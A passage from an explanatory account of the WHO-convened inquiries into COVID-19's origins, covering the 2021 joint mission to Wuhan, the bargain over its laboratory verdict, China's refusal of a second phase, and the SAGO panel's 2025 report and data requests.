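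The cold-chain hypothesis therefore had two versions. In one, people abroad contaminated frozen goods that China imported. In the other, an infected animal from a Chinese farm reached the Huanan market as frozen meat, which would be a form of animal spillover. Ben Embarek took the farm version seriously, but the verdict "possible" covered both, so it made the import version look more plausible than he thought it was. Chinese officials had been promoting the import version, which was the easiest way to place the start of the pandemic abroad. Fletcher (2021), in *SARS-CoV2 Virus Origins Report*, reported experts' complaints that the cold-chain verdict lacked rigour and that the ranking method was "foggy".

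The team defined the laboratory route narrowly, as the accidental infection of staff through laboratory activities. This leaves out a researcher who catches a virus while collecting samples in a cave. Ben Embarek later told TV2 that such a case belonged partly under direct transmission from bats, which he called a probable hypothesis. According to the South China Morning Post's *WHO denies shift on Covid-19 origin probe*, the joint report never mentions infection during fieldwork. Ben Embarek also pointed out that the suspected kinds of bat do not live wild around Wuhan, and that the people there most likely to have approached them worked in the city's laboratories, according to Medical Xpress' *Documentary probing COVID source puts China lab back under spotlight* (2021). The joint report rated direct transmission "possible to likely" without making clear that this route included the most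 plausible laboratory scenario.

The team also declined to consider deliberate release or engineering for release, citing other scientists who had ruled out such engineering from the genome. These exclusions did not cover the accidental escape of a virus altered in ordinary research. WIV staff had told the visitors about their hybrid viruses five days before the vote, but the chapter on the routes does not mention the hybrid viruses.

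The chapter gives six arguments against a laboratory incident. Two come from published genomes. The known bat and pangolin viruses are only distant relatives of the pandemic virus, and the features that had aroused suspicion also occur in natural viruses. Outsiders can check both claims, but neither does much to rule out a virus that a laboratory had collected and never described. A third is that laboratories were unlikely to have accidentally grown the virus from patients' samples, because surveillance had processed few samples and there was no sign of the virus in people before December 2019.

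The other three arguments depend on the laboratories' own reports that none had a record of a closely related virus, that their staff had been healthy and had no antibodies, and that the Wuhan CDC's move had caused no incident. These reports bear most directly on whether an accident happened, but the visitors had no documents to check them against. Liang nevertheless drew a stronger conclusion from the lack of any record. He said at the press conference that a laboratory origin was impossible, because a virus that no laboratory in China held could not have leaked from one.

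According to Devex's *Wuhan COVID-19 virus lab leak extremely unlikely*, Ben Embarek gave further reasons that day, saying that laboratory accidents were extremely rare and that anything was very unlikely to escape from a place like the WIV. The first reason needs a comparison, because animal viruses that start pandemics are extremely rare too. The team did not estimate which of these two events happens more often in a city with Wuhan's markets and laboratories.

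There may have been better evidence in China. The Associated Press reported that the Chinese government had secretly investigated the WIV. Gao Fu, then head of China's CDC, later said that the investigators had found no wrongdoing, but that he had not seen the details. The chapter on the routes does not mention this investigation. The investigation's records could have helped the WIV a good deal if outsiders had been able to read them.

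### The bargain over the laboratory passage

On 12 August 2021, TV2 broadcast a documentary in which Ben Embarek described how the passage on laboratories got into the report. He said that until 48 hours before the mission ended, the two sides had not agreed to discuss the subject in the report. His Chinese counterparts at first wanted nothing about laboratories, because they considered a leak impossible and discussing it a waste of time. He told them that nobody would find a report credible without it. They agreed on the condition that the team not recommend any specific studies to pursue the hypothesis. This account comes from the Washington Examiner, which drew on TV2's English version.

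TV2 also asked whether China had required the words "extremely unlikely". He replied, "It was the category we chose to put it in at the end ..." He may have been confirming that China demanded the phrase, or only that the team settled on it. U.S. Right to Know treats the phrase as part of the bargain, which is more than the quotation supports. The evidence for the condition about studies is much clearer.

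The study ended on 10 February, so the two sides were still bargaining on about the day of the show of hands. The members therefore rated the laboratory route at about the time their leaders were agreeing that no study would follow from the rating. Medical Xpress reports that the laboratory visits came after this bargaining, but they took place on 1 and 3 February, which is too early.

Ben Embarek had earlier given other reasons for the lack of a study. In February he told Science that following up the hypothesis would take a formal audit, which the team had neither the mandate nor the tools to do. He thought even WHO could not do one alone and that it would need a UN-wide approach. At the briefing in March he said the team had put its effort where it had strong leads. Both reasons may be true, but in giving them he did not disclose that the host had made the absence of a study a condition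 of the text.

At the same briefing he denied that anyone had pressured the team to remove a critical element from the report. His denial is consistent with the bargain he described, which limited what the team could add, but it fits less well with a later Associated Press finding that Liang got recent photographs of wildlife at the Huanan market removed from the final report. If that finding is right, the host used its influence over the text to play down the animal route as well as the laboratory route.

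Ben Embarek had some good reasons to accept the condition. He told Science that for a year it had been "mission impossible" even to put laboratories on the agenda of a meeting, and he told TV2 that he had made a conscious choice because he wanted other things in place before the visit ended. He got the WIV's answers on the record, but he could have done that without a verdict. The team could have printed the arguments and stated that it had not examined the laboratories closely enough to rate a laboratory origin. China might have refused that too, though it would not have required a study or an admission from the Chinese side.

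WHO replied that the documentary's interviews dated from March and April and contained no "new elements nor a change of position", the South China Morning Post reported. WHO also said all hypotheses were still open. Ben Embarek blamed the English translation, as WHO had at first. The virologist David Matthews said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to media coverage of Peter Embarek comments* that the remarks did not really change anything, since a scientist infected while sampling bats had always been one possible source. That is a reasonable response to the remark about fieldwork, but the bargain over studies was new to the public, whether or not WHO already knew about it.

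### From the press conference to the spring

The team first announced its verdicts at a joint press conference in Wuhan on 9 February. Manila Bulletin's *The WHO's China mission* (2021) reports that the two leaders differed over frozen goods. Liang emphasised that the virus could travel long distances on them, while Ben Embarek cautioned that nobody yet knew whether it could infect people from their surfaces. Ben Embarek also said that the team would not recommend further research into a laboratory origin.

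Chinese media welcomed the outcome. The Nation Thailand's *China claims propaganda win as WHO coronavirus mission leaves empty-handed* quotes a state newspaper that praised China's scientific and cooperative attitude, and the chief epidemiologist of China's CDC, who said that American laboratories should be investigated next. Yanzhong Huang, a Chinese health policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called China the big winner and warned against drawing conclusions from a few hours of conversation.

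WHO spokesman Tarik Jasarevic told U.S. Right to Know that the organization's leaders had not expected the verdict on laboratories. Within hours of the press conference, Jamie Metzl, who advised WHO on human genome editing, texted Tedros to urge him to say publicly that the laboratory hypothesis deserved full consideration. By 12 February, Tedros had told a briefing that all hypotheses remained open and needed further study, according to Reuters' *WHO says all hypotheses still open in probe of COVID-19 origins* (2021).

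Some members of the team complained that WHO was not supporting them, and on 15 February they argued with Tedros on a video call. Daszak wrote in an email that August that Tedros had "openly tried to get us to change the conclusions of our poll". Jasarevic denied this. He said Tedros had told the scientists that their position was unsubstantiated and that nobody could scientifically conclude "extremely unlikely" without access and information from China, but had not asked them to change it. The published verdict did not change. Tedros had convened the study, but the joint team controlled its conclusions, and half of that team was Chinese.

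WHO had planned to release a summary in February, but nothing appeared until the full report on 30 March. In the meantime, Chinese officials stressed that the Chinese participants had to approve the text. In *Chinese expert says COVID-19 origin research excludes lab leak* (2021), an interview relayed by China's National Health Commission, Liang said that the experts' vote had been unanimous and that future missions would therefore no longer focus on laboratories unless new evidence emerged. Ben Embarek had presented the scale as a planning aid that the team would revise regularly, but Liang treated it as a limit on the scope of Phase 2. The limit was hard to lift because most of the new evidence that could justify lifting it would have been in the laboratories.

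On the day the report came out, Tedros told member states that he did not believe the team's assessment of a laboratory incident was "extensive enough", and that he was ready to send further missions with specialist experts, according to UN News (2021). He also wanted access to biological samples from at least September 2019. A few hours later, Ben Embarek largely agreed with this description of the assessment. He said the team had not examined laboratories in the same depth as the other routes because they were not the main focus of the study. Unlike Tedros, he saw this as a reason not to go further without new evidence.

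Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, issued a joint statement the same day. In the statement, which the UK government published as *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*, they expressed concern that the study was "significantly delayed and lacked access to complete, original data and samples". They asked for independent experts to have full access to the data, research and personnel involved in the early stages of the outbreak. They did not mention laboratories or dispute any of the four verdicts, which made the statement easier for cautious governments to sign. Five of the ten countries that had supplied the outside experts signed it. Germany and France did not sign.

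Hong Kong Free Press' *China deflects questions after WHO chief revives lab leak theory* (2021) reported China's response. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said that the visitors had received full access to the laboratory's staff, research and work practices and had found a leak extremely unlikely. The claim of full access is hard to reconcile with Ben Embarek's statement that the team saw no laboratory books or documents. But critics had trouble rebutting the finding about a leak, because all the outside experts had endorsed it.

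Hung Nguyen, a member from Vietnam, told the March briefing that scientists had to reach some answer from the available data because the world needed one urgently. This is a fair defence of ranking the routes, but a weaker defence of the phrase "extremely unlikely", since a team short of data could have chosen a vaguer one. Dwyer said he was satisfied that there was no obvious evidence of a problem at the WIV, but added that a true forensic examination was much more complex and not what the team was there to do. Two weeks before, he had told The Wall Street Journal that he would have liked to see the actual data from the tests on staff.

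Outside scientists continued to criticise the study. A group organised by Metzl wrote that the report had confirmed its earlier fears about the team's mandate, independence and access, according to Health Policy Watch's *International scientists call on WHO to conduct full investigation into origins*. A letter in the journal Science in May was harder to dismiss as partisan, because its signatories thought a laboratory accident and a natural spillover were both still viable. They thought the team had not given the two balanced consideration, and they called for public health agencies and laboratories to open their records, and for an investigation under independent oversight that managed conflicts of interest. They also complained that only four of the 313 pages of the report and its annexes dealt with a laboratory accident. That count is slightly low, since the annex on the WIV visit has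 four pages and the main report about two more. The complaint about records was more serious, because more pages of spoken answers would have added little.

### What a clean visit or a refusal proves

A clean visit, on which the visitors see no sign of an incident, shifts the odds in the same way as a clean set of sickness records. Its weight is a ratio of two chances:

weight = P(nothing seen, given an incident) ÷ P(nothing seen, given no incident)

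The weight multiplies the odds of an incident, so a weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a weight near 0 greatly reduces them.

The table compares three kinds of visit, using illustrative figures. On a guided tour, the managers of a laboratory that had an accident would probably either conceal it or not know about it, so visitors would see nothing 95 per cent of the time. The middle row shows the same tour with one outside check, a test of stored staff blood by a laboratory that neither side runs. Independent auditors would choose their own records, samples and witnesses, and might miss a quarter of incidents. They would also find something suspicious in one innocent laboratory out of ten, because real laboratories have gaps in their logbooks and staff who fall ill.

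| Visit | Nothing seen, given an incident | Nothing seen, given no incident | Weight | If the chance was 10% before | If the chance was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided tour | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 9.6% | 49% |
| Tour with an outside blood test | 50% | 97% | 0.52 | 5.4% | 34% |
| Independent audit | 25% | 90% | 0.28 | 3.0% | 22% |

On these figures, the tour barely changes anyone's estimate. Ben Embarek told Science that the meetings in Wuhan had given the team "much more confidence" in its assessment, and he may have had better grounds for this than the first row reflects. Experienced scientists can notice evasions, and a nervous director may let something slip. If this gave the visitors a one-in-five chance of detecting an incident, the weight would be about 0.81, and an initial estimate of 10 per cent would fall to about 8.

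The same calculation can be used to find how thorough a visit would have to be to justify "extremely unlikely", if that means less than 1 per cent. To bring a person down from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a visit would need a weight of about 0.09, so it would have to detect about ten incidents out of eleven. Even the audit in the table would detect fewer than that, so the three-hour visit could not have changed a member's opinion that much. A member who left the WIV thinking an incident extremely unlikely must have thought it very unlikely on arrival, which may have been quite reasonable, or have relied on evidence from elsewhere, such as the published genomes.

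Several reassuring answers from the same laboratory are also weaker evidence than several independent tests. If a laboratory were hiding an accident, it would deny that an employee had been sick, that a blood test had been positive and that a virus was missing. Once visitors have taken the first denial into account, the others add almost no evidence.

The same test applies to a refusal. Its weight as evidence is the chance that a state would refuse inspectors if it had something to hide, divided by the chance that it would refuse if it had nothing to hide. A state that guards its sovereignty might refuse 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. Its refusal would have a weight of about 1.2 and would raise a 10 per cent suspicion that it is hiding something to about 12 per cent. A state that normally opens its laboratories might refuse 80 per cent of the time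 if it had something to hide, but only 20 per cent if it did not. Its refusal would have a weight of 4 and would raise the same suspicion to about 31 per cent.

China in 2021 looked more like the first state. It had withheld patient data, delayed the visit and resisted an independent audit of the WIV. A government may also refuse without knowing whether an accident happened, which moves the weight even closer to 1. Ben Embarek told TV2 that his counterparts may have resisted because an accident would mean human error, which officials did not like to admit, and because they worked in a system where everything was expected to look perfect. He said it could also be that someone wanted to hide something.

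## The refused second phase and the WHO advisory group, 2021 to 2026

In mid-July 2021 Tedros presented a plan for Phase 2 to WHO's member states at a closed meeting. Fletcher and Hoecklin (2021), in *China Rejects WHO Plan for Next Phase of COVID Origins Investigation*, reported its five priorities:

- combined studies of people, wildlife, farmed animals and the environment
- work in the places where the virus first circulated, and in neighbouring areas where animals carry related viruses
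- studies of animal markets in and around Wuhan
- tracing of animals back to their suppliers, with more epidemiology and early virus sequences
- audits of laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first human cases

The joint team had already recommended much of the first four, but the audits were new. The Chinese side had let the joint report discuss laboratories on condition that no study of them would follow, and Tedros was now proposing one. He told reporters that there had been "a premature push" to play down the laboratory theory. He said that he had been a laboratory technician and that accidents happen.

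China refused the second phase on 22 July, when Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of the National Health Commission, said at a press conference that the plan in some respects "disregards common sense and defies science". According to China Daily's *China calls for next-phase origin tracing in various regions, countries* (2021), Zeng also said that the visitors had gone everywhere and met everyone they wanted to in Wuhan, and that their results would stand the test of time.

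Chinese officials gave several reasons for refusing a second phase. Zhao Lijian of the Foreign Ministry said that nobody should repeat the work of Phase 1, "especially when a clear conclusion has been reached". He meant the joint team's conclusion that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely", which the team had reached without seeing any laboratory's records.

Zeng objected that the plan assumed China had leaked the virus by breaking research rules. The plan did single out laboratories near the first cases, and any institute would resent that. But auditors can inspect a laboratory without assuming that it broke rules or leaked the virus.

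Officials also said that the WIV had reported no leaks or staff infections since it opened in 2018, the year its level-4 laboratory began operating. Shi's group had been making hybrid viruses since 2015, so some of that work must have taken place in other laboratories, and the assurance as worded doesn't cover the years before 2018.

China's request for full consultation among member states was reasonable, though WHO and China had settled the 2020 terms without any such consultation. China wanted Phase 2 to concentrate on animals and on early cases in other countries. Chinese officials also called for an international investigation of Fort Detrick, an American military research centre in Maryland. US regulators had temporarily shut its high-security laboratories in 2019 because of problems decontaminating waste water. Investigators had a specific reason to start in Wuhan, because the first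 known patients lived there, though a government can fairly ask why inspectors should visit only its own laboratories.

The White House called China's position "irresponsible and frankly dangerous". Metzl wanted the United States and its allies to set up a separate inquiry that would protect Chinese whistleblowers. Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers University, told Fletcher and Hoecklin that much relevant material was outside China, with the WIV's American partner, its funders and the journals that had published its work. Such an inquiry could recover emails, grant proposals and early drafts without Beijing's consent, but it could not check the samples stored in Wuhan.

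WHO continued to call on governments to depoliticise the work and speed up efforts to examine every hypothesis, in a statement reported in CIDRAP's *WHO calls on countries to set aside differences in SARS-CoV-2 origin probe*. Koopmans, Daszak and other outside scientists from the joint team wrote in *Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) that the team's report was meant as the first step in a process that had since stalled, and that time was running out for key studies.

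### A panel that needs no host

At the July meeting Tedros also announced a permanent panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), to take over from the team that had gone to Wuhan. Its main jobs under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021) were to advise on a general framework for investigating new pathogens, which WHO published in 2024, and to independently evaluate the evidence on the origin of COVID-19.

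In October 2021, WHO chose 26 scientists from 700 applicants for its new advisory group, SAGO, according to *Covid-19* (Thacker, 2021), an article in the medical journal BMJ about alleged conflicts of interest in the group. SAGO later grew to 27 members, two more than its terms allowed. The table compares SAGO with the joint team.

| | Joint team, 2021 | SAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | WHO and China had to agree on the final list | WHO alone, after an open call |
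| Members working in China | 17 of 34 | 1 of 27 |
| Laboratory biosafety | Not among the skills sought | Among the skills sought; members included a government biosafety inspector |
| Disagreement | No provision for dissent | Minority opinions go into the meeting report |
| Consent to publish | Both halves of the team | WHO |
| Access to sites and records | Whatever the host agreed to show | None of its own |

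SAGO could therefore write that China had refused a request, which the joint report never quite did. But its work was now subject to WHO's veto instead of China's. WHO kept full control over the panel's reports, including whether to publish them, and could end a member's appointment whenever WHO's interest required it. The members deliberated in secret and could not speak for the group. It is better for WHO to hold a veto than a government whose laboratories are under suspicion. However, WHO still depends on that government's cooperation in the next outbreak, and the panel's terms did not protect findings that WHO might consider awkward.

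The new panel also overlapped with the old team. Erasmus MC's *WHO unveils new 26-member panel to restart study of the pandemic's origins* (2021) counted six members who had been on the international team, and Thacker counted seven. These members knew the Wuhan data better than anyone else available, but they would be reviewing a verdict they had voted for. Daszak, whose ties had drawn the most criticism, did not co-author SAGO's final report.

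SAGO did not change WHO's access to host countries. Maria Van Kerkhove, who led WHO's technical work on COVID-19, stressed in The Vibes' *WHO seeks experts for pandemic prevention group* that SAGO would not organise missions to China or anywhere else. The group could recommend missions, but WHO would still have to negotiate each one with the host country, the South China Morning Post reported.

### The first report and the end of Phase 2

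SAGO published preliminary findings on 9 June 2022. It found both leading explanations possible and asked China for more data, according to Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025). It also recommended auditing the laboratories around Wuhan, a step the 2020 terms had left out. Investigators would interview staff on site and review inventories, safety records, and the sickness and absence reports for 2019. Tenn's *WHO Restarts Investigation of COVID-19 Emergence with New Panel* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the laboratory theory a "lie".

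A footnote named three members who disagreed with including further laboratory studies: Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, Carlos Morel of Brazil and Yungui Yang of China. They saw no new scientific evidence to question the 2021 verdict. Liang had raised the same objection in 2021. The footnote was an improvement on 2021, when readers saw 34 experts in apparent agreement, because it showed who disagreed and about what.

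SAGO also followed up China's suggestion that the virus might have circulated elsewhere first. Researchers in Italy had reported antibodies in 111 of 959 blood samples from September 2019 onwards, and a French group had found them in 13 of 9,144 samples, the earliest from November 2019. WHO arranged for a laboratory in Rotterdam to retest what was left of the samples, but the laboratory could not confirm the results. The French figure is 0.14 per cent, so a test that wrongly flagged one clean sample in 700 would have produced it even with no infections. SAGO later noted that chance errors could explain the number of Italian positives, and that the study had no control samples from earlier years.

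The retests were quick and fairly cheap, requiring only a few leftover samples and a laboratory with no stake in the result, and they disposed of a claim that might otherwise have lasted for years. Nobody has done the same with the stored blood of the WIV's coronavirus group.

In February 2023 Nature reported that WHO had quietly shelved Phase 2. Van Kerkhove had told the journal that there was no phase two and that politics had hampered the work. The next day WHO denied that it had given up. Tedros said he had recently written to a senior Chinese official to ask for cooperation, and Van Kerkhove said Phase 2 had in a sense become SAGO. These accounts can both be true, because WHO was still pursuing the question but no longer had a plan for studies in China, and SAGO, as an advisory panel, could not carry them out.

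### The market sequences

A few weeks later, outside scientists obtained new data from China, though not through WHO. In late January 2023, researchers at China's CDC had uploaded raw genetic sequences from the Huanan market swabs to GISAID, an international database of virus genomes. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, came across them on 4 March, and an international group downloaded them. The files disappeared from public view after the group contacted the Chinese researchers. GISAID said the contributors were updating the records.

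SAGO learned of the data only through these outside researchers, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The Chinese team released its sequences when it published its analysis in Nature later that spring. Staff had taken the swabs in early 2020, a year before the joint team visited the same alleys and heard from the neighbours.

Earlier reports had shown which swabs contained the virus. Because a swab picks up everything on a surface, the raw sequences also included DNA fragments from animals that had been there, which analysts could match to species. The international group, led by Alexander Crits-Christoph, found genetic material from raccoon dogs, hoary bamboo rats and palm civets at stalls where swabs had also tested positive for the virus. Traces of raccoon dogs and bamboo rats were especially abundant in the part of the market that sold wildlife.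 Small differences in the DNA suggested that the raccoon dogs came from central or southern China, which gives investigators a region to search for the farms.

This settled whether live mammals had been at the market. The July 2020 terms had listed them there, but the joint report had found no verified reports of any. A 2021 study by Xiao and colleagues had already supported the terms by recording 38 species on sale in Wuhan between May 2017 and November 2019, including raccoon dogs, foxes and mink. The swab results were consistent with this, and SAGO concluded that animals able to catch the virus were at the market before it closed.

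The origin of the virus is much less clear from these data. Nobody can tell from a swab whether a raccoon dog was infected or was merely kept in a place where an infected trader later coughed. Jesse Bloom, an American virologist who reanalysed the sequences, found that 13 of the 14 samples richest in raccoon dog material contained no trace of the virus, and that the last contained a single fragment. But staff took the swabs weeks after any jump to people would have happened, when infected humans had been spreading the virus around the building for some time. Bloom's result therefore doesn't rule out infected raccoon dogs, and finding virus and animal DNA on the same swab doesn't show that the animal was infected.

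The finding that susceptible animals were at the market does little to show whether the virus jumped to people there or came from elsewhere and only spread there. The first explanation requires such animals, but they would probably have been present under the second too, because the market was known to sell them. The finding mainly removes an objection to the market explanation that should never have been available, since the host held the swabs that contradicted it.

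SAGO called the market data the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover. That is fair, but it also reflects how weak the other evidence is.

The swabs also contained both early branches of the virus, lineages A and B, which differ at two positions in the genome. A group led by Jonathan Pekar argued that the virus probably entered people at least twice. It dated the first human infection with lineage B to about 18 November 2019, with a range from 23 October to 8 December, and the first with lineage A to days or weeks later. Because most new viruses die out after infecting a few people, the group estimated that about eight separate jumps into people would have been needed for two to survive.

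Several jumps into people within a few weeks would fit a market full of infected animals better than a single laboratory accident. But the argument depends on no genuine human virus having existed halfway between lineages A and B, because such a virus would suggest that one lineage had evolved into the other in people. The best place to look for one is among genomes from the earliest patients, and China holds hundreds that nobody outside the country has seen.

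### The report of June 2025

SAGO published its full assessment on 27 June 2025, after 52 meetings. It considered four hypotheses, which it divided more sensibly than the joint team had.

The first was zoonotic spillover, directly from a wild animal or through an intermediate host. SAGO found that the available evidence best supported this, but could not say where, when or how it happened. The closest known relatives of the virus are bat viruses from Laos and China's Yunnan province, whose genomes are 96.8 and 96.1 per cent identical to its own, respectively. Both are too distant to be its direct source.

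The second hypothesis was a laboratory-related accident, which SAGO defined to include infection during fieldwork. The joint team had classified such infections as direct transmission from bats. SAGO wrote that it could neither rule out nor prove an accident, rather than calling one unlikely, because it had not received the information it needed to assess the hypothesis. This wording is less satisfying than a rating on a scale, but it describes much more accurately what a team can know about laboratories it has not examined.

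SAGO considered only the import version of the cold-chain hypothesis and found no evidence for it. In one Chinese survey, inspectors took more than 55 million samples from the cold chain between July 2020 and July 2021 and found 1,455 positives, or about one in 38,000. People worldwide were shedding far more virus in those months than in late 2019. Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive* reported that SAGO had ruled this hypothesis out. In its own report, SAGO was slightly more cautious and promised to look again if evidence appeared.

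The last hypothesis was that researchers had deliberately altered a virus, which then escaped. The argument is largely about the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein where a human enzyme can cut it, helping the virus enter cells. None of the closely related bat viruses has one. People who suspect engineering point out that laboratories have been inserting such sites into coronavirus spikes since 2006. They also cite DEFUSE, a grant proposal by Daszak's EcoHealth Alliance that included plans to introduce cleavage sites into bat viruses. An American defence agency turned it down in 2018. But more distant coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, have similar sites that arose naturally, and coronaviruses often swap pieces of genome.

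SAGO thought that natural evolution readily explained the site, but conceded that biological data did not rule out a man-made origin. A Lancet commission had reached much the same position in 2022, writing that the site alone does not show where the virus came from. A rejected proposal is not evidence that anyone did the work. Laboratory notebooks from 2018 and 2019 would show whether anyone did, but SAGO never saw any.

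"Best supported" therefore describes the available evidence, and governments had decided much of what was available. Scientists could use published data to study bat viruses, market swabs and where early patients lived, but they had hardly any data on a possible laboratory accident. A hypothesis that nobody is allowed to test will have less support than one that researchers have worked on for five years. Previous outbreaks and the cluster of cases around the market still count in favour of an animal origin, whatever the laboratories' records show. But the gap in support between the two hypotheses might shrink or widen considerably if those records were released.

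The evidence on animals also had large gaps, which SAGO illustrated by comparing it with the response to SARS. When the SARS virus jumped to people a second time, at the end of 2003, Chinese authorities tested animals as they culled them at the Xinyuan market in Guangdong province, and 14 of 18 were positive. They found antibodies in civets at one of four supplying farms. Over the next nine months, investigators visited breeding farms in 12 provinces. For COVID-19, SAGO knew of no results published since the joint report from the farms and traders that supplied the Huanan market.

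Chinese scientists presented a large survey to SAGO in January 2022. It found no trace of the virus in 32,479 samples from 218 species, but the presentation left out the farms' locations and the sampling methods. In a separate published study of 1,941 game animals, only 95 were raccoon dogs, and all the samples were collected after February 2020.

SAGO found it odd that no animals had tested positive. By October 2023 the World Organisation for Animal Health had recorded 775 animal outbreaks in 36 countries, mostly in animals that had caught the virus from people. China had reported none apart from pet hamsters in Hong Kong. The earlier figures can be explained innocently, because the big survey ended in November 2021, when strict controls kept human infections in China rare and the animals had few people to catch the virus from. It is harder to explain why nobody has reported an animal case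 there since the controls ended.

### What governments were asked for

SAGO said it had no original raw data from any source. The table lists the main requests and recommendations, with the responses WHO had recorded by June 2025.

| Requested or recommended | Response |
|---|---|
| **China** | |
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020, already in a Chinese database | Not released |
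| Genetic data from the market swabs | Released in 2023 |
| Species, numbers and sources of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets | No precise information |
| Tests on the farms and traders that supplied the Huanan market | No results since the joint report |
| Antibody tests on stored blood donations | Done and published by Chinese scientists; no positives |
| Health records of laboratory staff | Not provided |
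| Biosafety records and earlier audits at the WIV and the Wuhan CDC | Spoken assurances only |
| New audits and interviews at both laboratories | Refused; China proposed investigating laboratories abroad |
| **Germany** | |
| Data behind the government's assessment | A reply that the report was still in preparation |
| **United States** | |
| Data behind the government's assessments | Access not granted |

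The completed blood study and the published swab data show that China did not refuse everything. But Chinese institutions followed a pattern of publishing their own finished analyses, sometimes years late, and withholding whatever would have let outsiders do their own.

They also withheld from SAGO both the farm records that might support an animal origin and the laboratory records that might support an accident. A government that knew the virus came from a laboratory would have had every reason to hand over evidence pointing to a farm, and one that knew it came from a farm could have opened the laboratories. Withholding both seems more like the behaviour of a state that doesn't know the answer or dislikes all the possible ones, although this is only an inference.

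China's refusal to share the 508 sequences is the hardest to justify. A virus genome contains almost no information about the patient it came from, and the data were already in a database. Privacy is a better argument for withholding staff health records, but a laboratory could still remove the names or let an outside doctor read the files on the premises.

SAGO found one written description of working conditions at the WIV, in a 2025 scientific paper. The institute's researchers had isolated a newly discovered bat coronavirus that can enter human cells through ACE2. They reported doing so in a "BSL-2 plus" laboratory, a level-2 facility with negative air pressure and extra protection, and the institute's safety committee had approved it. SAGO thought countries should consider placing such viruses in a higher risk group. The paper is not evidence about 2019, but it shows that the biosafety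 level of the earlier work by Shi's group was worth asking about in 2021.

The German and American refusals weakened WHO's position too. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should open their files to a panel that the US government would not trust with its own. Intelligence agencies have to protect informants, just as hospitals have to protect patients. But readers outside these governments still have to take an American judgement about the WIV on trust, as the visitors to Wuhan had to trust the WIV's judgement of itself.

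### The names that were missing

Twenty-three of the 27 members signed the report. Morel resigned on 13 June 2025, two weeks before it came out, and asked not to be named as an author. Yang, Dedkov and Sowath Ly, of the Institut Pasteur in Cambodia, stayed on the panel but made the same request. A footnote records all this without giving reasons.

Three of the four members whose names are missing from the report had dissented over laboratory studies in 2022. Their names are probably missing because they still objected, but none of them had to give a reason. A fifth member, Maria Guzman of Cuba, signed the report but said in a footnote that she disagreed with evaluating a laboratory incident at all. Her footnote is more useful to readers than the four missing names because it shows which part of the report she rejected.

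There is no public evidence that Yang or Dedkov took instructions from a government, which SAGO's rules forbade, though critics might suspect pressure because the two worked at institutes in China and Russia. A clearer problem is that Yang sat on a panel that was judging the work of Yang's own institute. Yang was deputy director of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, which had helped to present the survey of 32,479 animal samples. Such overlap was normal on the joint team but an exception on SAGO, where the other members could publish without Yang's agreement.

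Four of the 23 who signed (Farag, Fischer, Hung Nguyen and Watson) had been on the international team in 2021, when they voted for "extremely unlikely" after spending a few hours at the WIV. Four years later, with no further access to it, they signed the statement that nobody could yet assess the laboratory hypothesis. New evidence about laboratories can explain little of the change, because there was so little of it. They were working under different rules, and no longer needed a counterpart's consent or had to choose a step on a scale.

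When Tedros released the report, he likewise said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration, "including zoonotic spillover and lab leak" (WHO, 2025).

### China's position in 2025

The Chinese government had already said, in an April 2025 white paper on COVID-19 from its State Council Information Office, that the work of tracing the virus's origins in China was finished. According to SAGO, the paper gave frozen or chilled products from outside China as the source and cited no new evidence for this. SAGO also disagreed that the work was finished.

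The white paper went further than the joint report, which China still praised. The joint team had called the cold chain "possible" and an intermediate animal "likely to very likely". It had also recommended many further studies inside China, with the agreement of all 17 Chinese members. Zeng's statement that the joint report had stood the test of time would also apply to those recommendations.

China also repeated its proposal that investigators examine laboratories in other countries that had studied coronaviruses. SAGO accepted part of this, and its list of outstanding studies includes following up any suggestive evidence from such laboratories before December 2019. But SAGO put an independent review of the laboratories near the Huanan market first, and described that review as "not conducted despite numerous advocacy attempts".

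### The intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies had sources that scientists lacked, but they disagreed too. In the assessment declassified in June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies judged, with low confidence, that a natural infection was more likely. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy, with low confidence, favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and one other agency were undecided. All of them agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and almost all agreed that nobody had genetically engineered it. They had found no direct evidence of an accident, or of the virus in a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Two months later German newspapers reported that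 in 2020 their country's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 per cent. None of the agencies has published the evidence behind its judgement, so outsiders cannot tell whether those that agree reached their views independently or relied on the same few reports.

### The question in 2026

In February 2026 Nature published a commentary by the 23 people who wrote the SAGO report. *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes insights from what it calls the "world's first comprehensive investigation into how a pandemic started". SAGO did cover a wider range of subjects than the joint team, from bat genomes to laboratory safety, but "comprehensive" is a generous word for an investigation that had no raw data.

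WHO had meanwhile begun to replace the panel, calling for new experts in July 2025. WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026), issued on 27 April, named 24 people to serve until 2028 and gave the public until 11 May to comment. Eight of the 24 had signed the 2025 report, including Marietjie Venter, the panel's first chair, and two biosafety specialists. Only Fischer had also been in Wuhan with the joint team. One proposed member works in Hong Kong and none in mainland China or Russia. This makes another dispute over signatures less likely, but it also leaves the panel with fewer members who could make an informal request to a Chinese laboratory. Having such members was one of the joint team's few advantages.

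By December 2026, WHO had announced neither further data from China nor a new mission. Some of the outstanding studies could still be done. Hospitals and research institutes in China and neighbouring countries may hold respiratory samples from the autumn of 2019, and veterinary laboratories may have kept animal samples from before January 2020. SAGO thought it still worth tracing the market's animals back to their farms, even after five years. It warned that new tests on live animals might help prevent another spillover but were unlikely to reveal the source of this one.

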